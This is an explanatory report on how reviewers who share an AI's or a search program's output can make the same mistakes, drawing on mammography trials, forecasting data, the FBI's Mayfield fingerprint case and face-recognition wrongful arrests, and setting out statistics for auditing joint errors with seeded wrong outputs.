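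The trial may yet provide a better comparison. Kristina Lång, the lead investigator, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that her team is still reviewing which interval cancers readers missed and whether they were visible in retrospect. The team is also running the AI on the standard group's mammograms. That would identify the women in both groups with a score of 10, all of whom should have had two readers. Because the trial assigned women at random, comparing the missed cancers in these two sets would show what readers missed when both saw the AI's output and when neither did.

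### Germany: one reader with AI, or both

Germany's PRAIM study comes closer to having two reviewers use the same AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and either could send the case to a consensus conference. Each radiologist chose for each case whether to use a viewer with AI. Both used it for 107,769 women, only one for 152,970, and neither for 201,079.

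The main results combine the first two sets of women into one AI group, so they don't show whether sharing the AI led to more joint misses than giving it to one reader. After adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7. Counting interval cancers takes two to three years of follow-up.

The viewer tagged about 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal before the radiologist opened them. For a small number that the AI rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and the suspect area only after the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. This "safety net" is a working example of having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's.

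Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but an alert means only that one radiologist had judged the case normal, and the other might have flagged it anyway. The claim may still be largely right. The adjusted difference between the groups was one extra cancer per 1,000 women, which would amount to about 260 in a group this size (confidence interval roughly 80 to 440), so the AI probably helped find many cancers that both radiologists would have missed.

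New joint misses would be most likely when the AI wrongly tags an examination "normal". In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had also tagged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. If cancer was equally common in both sets, radiologists in the AI group missed some cancers that those in the control group would have found.

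That explanation may be wrong. Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer, and the AI viewer lacked some functions that help with suspicious images. They may have switched to the ordinary viewer when something looked wrong, which would have moved cancers into the control group. They also sent almost the same share of normal-tagged examinations to consensus in both groups, 5.2% with AI and 5.1% without, so there is no sign that they cleared these cases without careful review. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference is barely distinguishable from chance.

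Radiologists in the AI group spent less time on these cases, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, and truly normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway.

### Cancers that are hard for both people and software

In the older British trial of software that marks suspicious features, readers working without the software were more likely to miss the cancers that it also missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, report that the 50 unaided readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings. Of those misses, 427 were on the roughly 16 cancers that the software missed, and 314 were on the other 44 or so. The readers therefore missed the cancer in about 53% of readings where the software had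 failed to mark it, and in about 14% of the rest.

When the same readers used the software, the two rates were about 55% and 13%. Taken as *a* and *b*, these rates add about 0.036 to the covariance between two readers' misses. The rates without the software already add 0.030, more than four-fifths of that amount. An analyst who had only the aided readings would wrongly attribute the whole 0.036 to the software.

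The software tended to help reviewers with the easier cancers and hinder them with the hardest, so it probably made them somewhat more likely to miss the same cancers, even though the average miss rate barely changed.

Newer systems also perform poorly on many of the cancers that people miss. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of screen-detected cancers but only 40.0% of interval cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, Google's system detected 25.0% of interval cancers. The 2024 study of difficult lesions that Amoei and colleagues cite is consistent with these results.

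Some of this overlap is not error, because readers will miss a tumour that isn't on the image whether or not they use AI. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* compares interval cancers that had left some visible sign at screening with those that had not, and the AI flagged the visible ones more often.

These figures support some optimism about sharing an AI, because a tool that flags a quarter or more of the cancers that double reading missed could prevent many joint misses. For the remaining missed cancers, both readers would see a reassuring score. A low score could also cause new misses. In the Norwegian data, 21 of the 69 screen-detected cancers that the AI scored below the maximum had been selected by only one of the two radiologists. If that radiologist had dismissed the case because of the score, nobody would have caught the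 cancer.

### Forecasters who can consult the same models

Forecasting websites combine predictions from many people, any of whom can privately consult a language model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to such a crowd. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

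The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Suppose two forecasters give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads. After each toss, both are off by half in the same direction, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake. Events that nobody could have foreseen raise the correlation between the models' errors in the same way, so some of the 0.77 reflects unpredictability, the forecasting equivalent of case difficulty.

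To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But new information could have moved people towards the eventual outcome, and often towards the models' forecasts, without anyone consulting a model. The regression separates the two:

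change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient β₂ is the share of its gap with the models that the crowd closed, beyond its movement towards the truth. The estimate was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073, p = 0.36), so the study did not detect any transmission.

The study would probably have missed a small effect. If the true value were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. The effect would have to be about 0.063 for an 80% chance of detection. Because statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting the smaller effect would take nearer 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that around 500 would be enough, which looks too low.

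The timing also weakens the test. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, many forecasters may not have started using it for forecasting, and Spiro compared their forecasts with those of later models, which they could not have consulted. The crowd also had little reason to defer to a model, since its mean squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model. Reviewers who are less accurate than their AI, or who have to use it, could behave quite differently.

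Spiro also compared the crowd's average errors with the models' across five topics. The two already had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT, perhaps because the models had learned from what people wrote. Five topics are too few to be sure, but if he is right, a person and a model can make the same mistake without either having influenced the other.

### Higher agreement is not the same as more shared errors

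Organisations can measure how often reviewers agree much more easily than how often they are wrong together, because agreement doesn't require knowing the right answer. For two equally accurate reviewers making a yes-or-no decision, the two are related as follows:

share of cases on which they agree = 1 − 2 × (individual error rate − joint error rate)

Agreement between reviewers rises when they make fewer errors, but also when they make the same number of errors and share more of them. In the head-scan example, two radiologists who share the AI each miss 4.9% of bleeds, both miss 1.84%, and they agree on 93.9%. Two radiologists who each missed 3.2% independently would agree just as often, but both would miss only 0.1%. An organisation that tracked only agreement could not tell these pairs apart, although the pair sharing the AI jointly misses about 18 times as many bleeds.

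Low agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the simulated double reading, second readers disagreed with the AI far more often than with a radiologist, and the final decisions were less accurate. Much of the disagreement usefully corrected errors, but the AI's readings had more errors to correct than the radiologist's.

The distinction between agreement and accuracy matters most where no biopsy or later event will show who was right. People who label data for machine learning may see a label that a machine has already filled in. If two of them leave it unchanged, they agree even if the label is wrong. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules. At that rate, two participants picked at random would agree about such a figure 57% of the time, and both would be wrong in five out of six of those agreements.

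The same problem arises in peer review of scientific papers, where shared errors are harder to count. If two reviewers ask the same language model for a manuscript's weaknesses, both may report the same objection. The editor would normally take that agreement as a sign that the objection is sound, but both reviewers may just have accepted the same suggestion. Somebody would have to check the objection against the manuscript to find out whether they shared an error.

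## Investigated cases in which several people confirmed the same wrong match

In May 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after three of its fingerprint examiners agreed that he had left a print on a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings. On 19 May, while Mayfield was still in jail, a court-appointed expert reached the same conclusion. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to another man. The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General interviewed about 70 people and consulted three outside fingerprint experts for *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

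### Who looked, and what they already knew

The error began when Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint laboratory, marked seven features on a digital image of the Madrid print and ran it through the Integrated Automated Fingerprint Identification System (IAFIS). This matching program predated modern AI, but the examiners used its output much as reviewers use the output of a shared AI system. The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people, and IAFIS listed the candidates with the highest similarity scores, up to 20 for each database.

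Green decided that the fourth candidate on one list had left the print. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, a chapter of the review, he then stopped comparing the others, which was normal practice. At that point he knew the candidate's FBI number but not his name. Everyone after him looked at a candidate that somebody else had already picked out:

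| Who compared the prints | Earlier verdicts they knew of | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, first examiner | None | Mayfield's |
| John Massey, official verifier | Green's | Mayfield's |
| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Green's, then Massey's | Mayfield's, without a full examination |
| Two colleagues, informally | Green's, for at least one of them | None; both saw differences |
| Spanish police laboratory | The FBI's | Not Mayfield's |
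| Kenneth Moses, court-appointed expert | The FBI's | Mayfield's |

Massey was a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, working on contract. One of the two informal viewers found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other noticed clear details in the upper left of the print that didn't match Mayfield's finger, and thinks he may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Neither had an official role, so their doubts had no effect on the result. Another unit chief reviewed the written report, but only for format and required contents.

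On 13 April, the Spanish police reported a negative result. Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's identification, and the Americans at the meeting thought most of the Spanish examiners were impressed. Two Spanish officials from the meeting later said that nobody on their side had agreed with the FBI. Their laboratory had three teams re-examine the prints and consulted an outside expert, and all rejected the match. In mid-May, the laboratory matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in IAFIS.

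Moses examined the print for the court. Mayfield's lawyers had chosen him from three experts the FBI laboratory had recommended. He called the identification "quite difficult" but found 16 matching points. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May, four days after Mayfield's release.

### What led the examiners to agree

Another chapter of the DOJ review, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, lists the unusual similarity of the two men's fingerprints first among the causes. Examiners look for "points", the places where a ridge ends or splits. Green charted 15 points that the Madrid print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them also fitted Daoud's finger, in roughly the same positions and with the same number of ridges between them.

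Finding so many real points of similarity led the examiners to make a second error. They began to read features of Mayfield's clear print into blurred parts of the Madrid print. Five of the points they charted do not match anything on Daoud's finger. Green had marked seven features before he saw Mayfield's print, and none of the five was among them.

The Inspector General names four further causes. The examiners relied on tiny details, such as pores, that can look different in two prints from the same finger. They made too little allowance for points where they couldn't tell whether a ridge ended or split. They explained away differences, attributing the whole upper left of the print to a second touch, possibly by another person. When the Spanish police disagreed, the laboratory said within two days that it was certain, without finding out why they disagreed.

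Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The examiners didn't know this when they identified him, but they had learned it by the time the Spanish police objected. The Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the identification.

Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI blamed Green's mistake on excessive faith in the search program, IAFIS. The Inspector General disagreed, because IAFIS had produced a list of candidates rather than a single answer, and Green had searched at least seven other Madrid prints without declaring a match. IAFIS had also ranked Mayfield only fourth. Automation bias therefore explains little of the mistake.

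### The shared candidate and the known verdict

Two things could have linked the examiners' errors. They all saw the same deceptive candidate, and everyone after Green knew that an FBI examiner had already declared a match.

Green had no earlier verdict to follow, so his error can only have come from the candidate. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, so his error came at least partly from their verdicts. Massey's error cannot be classified, because he declined to be interviewed and FBI rules had not required him to record his reasons.

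Several members of the international panel thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey, partly because Moses reached the same conclusion without any FBI colleagues to please. But Moses knew the FBI's verdict, which weakens that argument, and he later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". By his account, though, the candidate print influenced him more than the verdict did, because he changed his mind on finding eight matching points, more than he had ever known two people to share.

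The Spanish examiners saw the same candidate and knew the same verdict but still rejected the match, so neither influence made the error inevitable. A different FBI verifier might also have stopped it, since two colleagues had noticed differences. But even a refusal might not have been enough, because the procedures at the time allowed a supervisor to ask a second verifier if the first declined, without recording the refusal.

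### Why a search finds the most convincing wrong person

A database search selects people because their fingerprints resemble those left at the scene. A man whom detectives suspect for another reason, such as a witness seeing his car nearby, has no particular reason to have similar prints if he is innocent. But if the right person is missing from the database, the candidates at the top of the list are the wrong people whose prints look most like the evidence. The Inspector General describes an IAFIS search as designed to find the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner".

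The larger a fingerprint database is, the more likely it is to contain a wrong print that closely resembles the one from the crime scene. Suppose one wrong fingerprint in 100 million is similar enough to a particular crime-scene print to fool an experienced examiner. For a suspect found through ordinary detective work, the chance that any of his ten fingers would do so is 1 in 10 million. A database of 47 million people holds about 470 million fingerprints, so it would be expected to contain between four and five such prints, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 99%.

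IAFIS also ranked candidates by the arrangement of their points, which was largely what persuaded the examiners. A print that wrongly gets a high score is therefore likely to seem convincing to one examiner after another. Such errors raise the joint error probability most, as in the shared-input model when some AI errors are much more convincing than others.

A larger database could increase joint errors without changing the error rate of a single examiner. Suppose expanding a database halves the share of searches that return a wrong person, from 10% to 5%, because the right person is more often in it. The remaining wrong candidates are closer lookalikes, so an examiner accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. One examiner accepts a wrong person in 3% of searches both before and after. Two examiners whose errors are otherwise independent would both accept the wrong person in 0.9% of searches before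 the expansion and 1.8% after.

### What the FBI changed

At the time of the Mayfield error, FBI examiners could choose their own verifiers and consult them. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2011) reports that supervisors had since begun choosing the verifier, who had to record a separate examination on unmarked photographs. Examiners also had to document the features of a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print, which makes it easier to spot features that an examiner found only after seeing the suspect's print.

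Ordinary verifiers still knew the first examiner's conclusion, but for cases that rested on a single print, as Mayfield's did, the laboratory added a blind verification by someone from a different team who didn't know it. Blind verifiers also received some prints that the first examiner had excluded or found inconclusive, so they couldn't assume that every pair was a match. They worked from photographs rather than IAFIS screens, which would have shown that the program had selected the candidate. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion from the materials they received.

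These changes address the problem of verifiers knowing the first examiner's conclusion, but not the problem of both examiners comparing the same candidate print. A blind verifier given the Madrid print and Mayfield's would still have seen ten points that seemed to agree. An internal FBI team had proposed adding decoy prints to the verifier's package, but the laboratory found them difficult and time-consuming to prepare. Decoys would have made it less obvious which print the first examiner had chosen, but they might not have protected Mayfield, because few would have resembled the Madrid print as closely as his did.

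The laboratory continued to have examiners who disagreed first discuss the case and try to settle it. The Inspector General had suggested sending such cases to new examiners, because one examiner might talk the other into agreeing. As a partial safeguard, the laboratory required blind verification of any identification that came out of a dispute before reporting it.

### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches

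Face-recognition systems also select lookalikes, and police officers may have far less training in comparing faces than FBI examiners have in comparing fingerprints. In September 2023, a system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to someone the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that security staff stopped Killinger and called the police, and that he was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer phoned a sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish who he was.

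The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with staff at the state's motor vehicle department, which would explain the licence. Like the FBI's theory of a second touch, this explanation allowed the officer to keep believing the match by assuming an unlikely event. According to the amended complaint in Killinger's lawsuit, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

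Security staff, an officer and a sergeant had all acted on the match, though the sergeant was relying on what the officer told him by phone. His idea of checking fingerprints was sound, because a face-recognition system doesn't select people by their fingerprints, but the check should have come before the arrest.

In a more recent case, Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a Fargo detective sought a warrant based on a match from software licensed to the police in neighbouring West Fargo. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, a second-hand account of the lawsuit, reports that the West Fargo police had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In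 March 2026, Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation, but the more detailed claims remain allegations.

Asking an eyewitness to confirm a match may add less protection than it seems to. If police put the system's candidate in a photo line-up, the witness sees someone the software selected for looking like the culprit. Even an honest witness with a good memory could pick that person because of the resemblance. The resemblance could also mislead two officers who compare the candidate's face with the camera image, as the EU's two-person rule appears to allow.

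Evidence that the search did not use, such as where a suspect lives, is a better check. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles from the thefts. Robert Dillon, who sued several Florida police agencies in June 2026, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had approached a child. His complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that officers "built a case to confirm" the system's suggestion instead of testing it. We should expect such distances when a search covers a whole state or country, since most possible lookalikes live far from the crime. The FBI had similar evidence about Mayfield. His passport had expired and agents found no record of foreign travel, so they considered whether he had used a false name or touched the bag before someone took it to Spain.

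In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed. Police had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud after a face-recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling did not decide whether the detective was liable.

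### Why the cases give no error rate

The Mayfield record shows in detail how four experienced examiners made the same mistake, but not how often this happens. Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, told the Inspector General that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one began with a computer search. That fits the selection effect, but the same pattern would appear if searches were no riskier than other methods and about 96% of all identifications began with one. Smith's count also doesn't show how many of the errors a second examiner had failed to catch.

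Public records also contain far more failures than successes. Attack of the Fanboy cites an expert's count of at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. Nobody has a comparable count of the wrong candidates that officers rejected. West Fargo's refusal became public only because Fargo made an arrest and Lipps sued.

Laboratory records of agreement also don't show how well verification works. Wieners said his unit had completed thousands of identifications since he became its chief in 2001, and he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. The Inspector General thought this might be because the first examiners worked carefully, or because verification screened out very little. Even the Mayfield error was discovered partly by luck. Spanish police found documents with Daoud's name after a raid on a flat near Madrid, and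 had his fingerprints on file because of an immigration violation. Without those documents, the two laboratories might never have settled their disagreement.

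## Measuring the dependence in a particular review process

An organisation can find out how many mistakes its reviewers share by giving them cases with known answers and counting how often they are wrong together. It cannot learn this from records of past agreement.

### Setting up the audit

Some of these cases can come from the archive, where a biopsy or a later event has settled the answer. Others can be seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. When reviewers work from an AI's output, the seeded error is a wrong output. Seeding saves a lot of work if the AI is rarely wrong. For example, if it errs on 5% of cases, collecting 200 of its real errors requires establishing the right answer for about 4,000 ordinary cases. The audit also needs cases the AI gets right, since reviewers make mistakes on those too.

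An audit of joint errors needs right answers that don't come from a vote among reviewers, because a vote would count the most widely shared mistakes as correct. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a commercial test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. On the three bullets that were harder to exclude, 19% of the answers were false matches and almost half were "inconclusive". The test provider counted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. A second AI is no better as a judge. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, one model re-checked 40 decisions and agreed with all of them, but the paper declines to call this verification because the models' errors may be correlated.

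Both reviewers must see the same case with the same AI output, and the organisation must record each verdict before they discuss it. The Houston Forensic Science Center sends its firearms examiners mock cases disguised as police work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 such cases with no false matches and no false exclusions, but each result is the consensus of two examiners. In one case, the second examiner correctly concluded that two distorted bullets came from the same gun, while the first was undecided. After discussing the case, they reported "inconclusive". The laboratory's manager thought that answer appropriate, but an audit that kept only the final answer would not have shown that the examiners had disagreed.

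Houston's examiners reported "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons, so an audit also needs a rule, set in advance, for counting inconclusive verdicts. If a reviewer who reached one would send the case to someone else, it may be fair to count the error as caught.

Finally, neither reviewer should know the other's verdict, unless they normally would and the organisation wants to measure the combined effect. Scurich and Albright cite a study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study does not show whether the extra disagreements caught errors.

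### A worked example with 200 seeded errors

Suppose an organisation slips 200 wrong AI outputs into the work of two reviewers, A and B. A misses 60 of them and B misses 50, including 40 that both miss:

| | B catches the error | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches the error | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| A misses it | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The joint error rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the expected rate would be 30% × 25%, or 7.5%, which is 15 cases. The observed 40 cases are about 2.7 times that number.

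B repeats 40 of A's 60 misses, a conditional error rate of 67%, compared with B's overall miss rate of 25%. With that overall rate, THERP's equation for high dependence gives 62.5%, so B's conditional rate is just above that level. When two reviewers are not equally accurate, the conditional rate depends on whose misses are used as the starting point, and here A repeats 80% of B's misses.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. With *r* for each reviewer's error rate:

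phi = (joint error rate − r_A × r_B) / √(r_A(1 − r_A) × r_B(1 − r_B))

The correlation here is (0.20 − 0.075) / √(0.21 × 0.1875), or 0.63. For comparison, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake images offered as legal evidence, reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between the results of different AI models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

B's check still stops 20 of the 60 errors that A let through, but an independent reviewer with B's miss rate would have stopped 45.

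### Why the errors still coincide when the AI is always wrong

In the simplest shared-input model, two reviewers' errors are linked only because the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In this example the AI was wrong all 200 times, so the model predicts a phi of zero. The phi of 0.63 must come from something else, most likely differences between the AI's errors.

Suppose 50 of the wrong outputs are very convincing, and A misses 48 and B misses 41. Of the other 150, A misses 12 and B misses 9. Even if the reviewers' errors are independent within each group, they will both miss about 40 outputs, 39 of the convincing ones and one of the others. The same counts could arise if the reviewers had trained together, if B had seen A's verdicts, or if 50 of the cases were simply hard.

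If two comparable reviewers without the AI both got the same 25 of the 200 cases wrong, the AI's wrong outputs would account for about 15 of the 40 joint errors. The organisation would then have to compare those 15 with the number of joint errors that the AI prevents when it is right.

### From the seeded cases to the whole caseload

The 20% applies only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the audit also includes 800 cases with correct AI outputs, on which A and B each err 16 times, once on the same case. Pooling all 1,000 cases gives a joint error rate of 4.1%, but this figure depends on the organisers' choice to make a fifth of the outputs wrong. If the AI errs on 5% of real cases, the estimate for the caseload is:

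0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.125% = 1.1%

Phi also changes with the mix of cases, from 0.55 for the pooled cases to 0.32 after reweighting them to a 5% AI error rate. Organisations should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and combine them only by weighting them to a realistic AI error rate.

Missed problems and false alarms also need separate counts. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the correlation between two AI models' errors could differ between cases they should approve and cases they should reject. The Chinese lung-scan trial found something similar in human committees, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers when they used the AI.

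### An audit for a clinician and a model

Amoei and colleagues propose a similar audit for a hospital considering a language model as a second check on its doctors. A doctor records a diagnosis and plan without the model, a fixed version of the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen beforehand. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. The hospital later repeats the audit with doctors who can see the model's answers, because the first audit shows only what the model could catch in principle.

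In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's overall error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%, and independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. The table compares this pair with reviewers A and B:

| Measure | Reviewers A and B, AI always wrong | Doctor and model |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | 20% | 1.5% |
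| Expected if independent | 7.5% | 0.71% |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Second errs, given that the first has erred | 67% (25% overall) | 16% (7.5% overall) |
| Phi | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The ratios are fairly close, but the dependence is far stronger between A and B. The ratio can be higher when errors are rare. Its maximum is 10.5 for the doctor and the model, but only 3.3 for A and B, because they cannot both miss more than the 50 that B missed. If an organisation reports only the ratio, rare errors will look more strongly dependent than common ones.

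Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the joint error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. In the example, that limit is 0.86%. The observed rate of 1.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, all of it above the limit, so this model would fail. They would set a tighter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

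At these error rates, however, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Those pass rates are consistent with a rule that the whole confidence interval must lie below the limit. Under that rule, a pair could pass a 1,000-case audit with at most two joint errors, but about seven would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly all the other 1,000-case audits would be inconclusive, and Amoei and colleagues would then have the hospital judge more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

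### When both parties are human

Two people who share an AI output need a different limit on joint errors. In the opening example of easy and hard scans, two radiologists who had no AI and no contact with each other made 1.64 times as many joint errors as independence predicted, so they would exceed a limit of 1.2. A fairer limit would be the joint error rate of two comparable reviewers without the AI.

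Because the AI's output now informs both verdicts, the organisation also has to record whether the AI was right in each case, which raises the number of possible outcomes from four to eight. Testing people also costs more than testing models, because two people have to read every case, whereas a model can work through 20,000 cheaply. Reviewers may remember a case if they see it again, so testing the same pair with and without the AI requires a long gap between tests or a second set of cases.

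Because reviewers rarely work in one fixed pair, shared errors can be measured across all possible pairs. If *n* reviewers judge the same case and *k* of them err, the share of possible pairs in which both err is k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)). Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care doctors with 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range describes the individual errors, both doctors would have failed to deal adequately with each error in between 41% and 55% of all possible pairs.

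Hardly any of that comes from dependence. Two doctors who each miss about 70% of errors would both miss 49% of them if their misses were independent, and the four errors seem to have been about equally hard to catch. The doctors' phi would be close to zero, yet the second doctor would still miss most of the errors the first one missed. An organisation therefore needs both phi and the joint error rate to judge whether its double check works.

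For a panel that votes, phi converts roughly into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average phi)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average phi of 0.39 for nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Reviewers A and B would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviewers on the incorrect outputs.

### How many cases to use

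The conditional error rate is calculated only from the cases that the first reviewer got wrong, so its margin of error is wider than the size of the audit suggests. B's 67% comes from 60 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 77%. With a tenth as many seeded errors and the same proportions, it would come from six cases, and the interval would be 30% to 90%, which includes both moderate and high dependence.

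An audit that finds no joint errors can also mislead. The 40 agreements in *We Fixed the Scorer First* are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 7%. As a rule of thumb, if there are no errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so ruling out a joint error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint errors.

In the head-scan example, two radiologists who shared an AI both missed the same bleed 1.84% of the time, compared with 1% for two who worked independently without it. A hospital would need roughly 3,100 bleeds for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But among bleeds the AI failed to outline, the rates were 36% and 1%, so a few dozen cases would be enough. This is another reason to oversample the AI's errors and reweight the results afterwards.

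Several errors in one document provide less statistical information than the same number spread across separate documents. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted 9 or 12 errors in each scientific paper, found that AI reviewers agreed more about which papers were difficult than about which individual errors they caught. An analyst who treats every planted error as independent will report too narrow a confidence interval.

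### Making the seeded errors realistic

Seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones make reviewers look better than they are. Scurich and Albright report that the head of the company behind the bullet test acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. Houston instead made its firearms cases deliberately difficult, and Neuman and colleagues warn that the rate of inconclusive results may therefore not represent ordinary work.

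The wrong outputs used in a test also have to fall mainly on cases that people find difficult, because real AI errors tend to occur there, as in the mammography studies. If the organisers attach wrong outputs to cases picked at random, they will probably find too few joint errors. The AI's own past mistakes are a better source of wrong outputs, provided that the reviewers have not seen them.

Ghanem offers a check designed for one system that writes software and another that verifies it. The check divides the verifier's miss rate on flaws the writing system produced by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. If reviewers missed 45% of an AI's real errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 1.5, and the planted errors would be too easy to catch. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of flaw.

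The set should include things the AI left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. People may not have the same trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

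### Keeping the test hidden

Reviewers tend to look more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones.

In Houston, a quality division separate from the laboratory disguises planted cases as real ones. It invents names, dates of birth and addresses, copies the police department's packaging and wording, and submits the evidence through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts recognised only 51 of 973 planted cases. The division also takes precautions to keep the fakes from doing harm, such as assigning planted fingerprints only to property and nonviolent crimes so that nobody searches them in state or national databases. An organisation that seeds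 wrong AI outputs would similarly need to withdraw them before anyone acted on them.

Planted cases stay disguised only if they are rare, which slows the audit. Houston's firearms section aims for planted cases to make up about 5% of its caseload, or one case a month. At that pace, planting 200 cases would take almost 17 years. A team that reviews 4,000 AI outputs a month could plant 40 each month and finish in five months.

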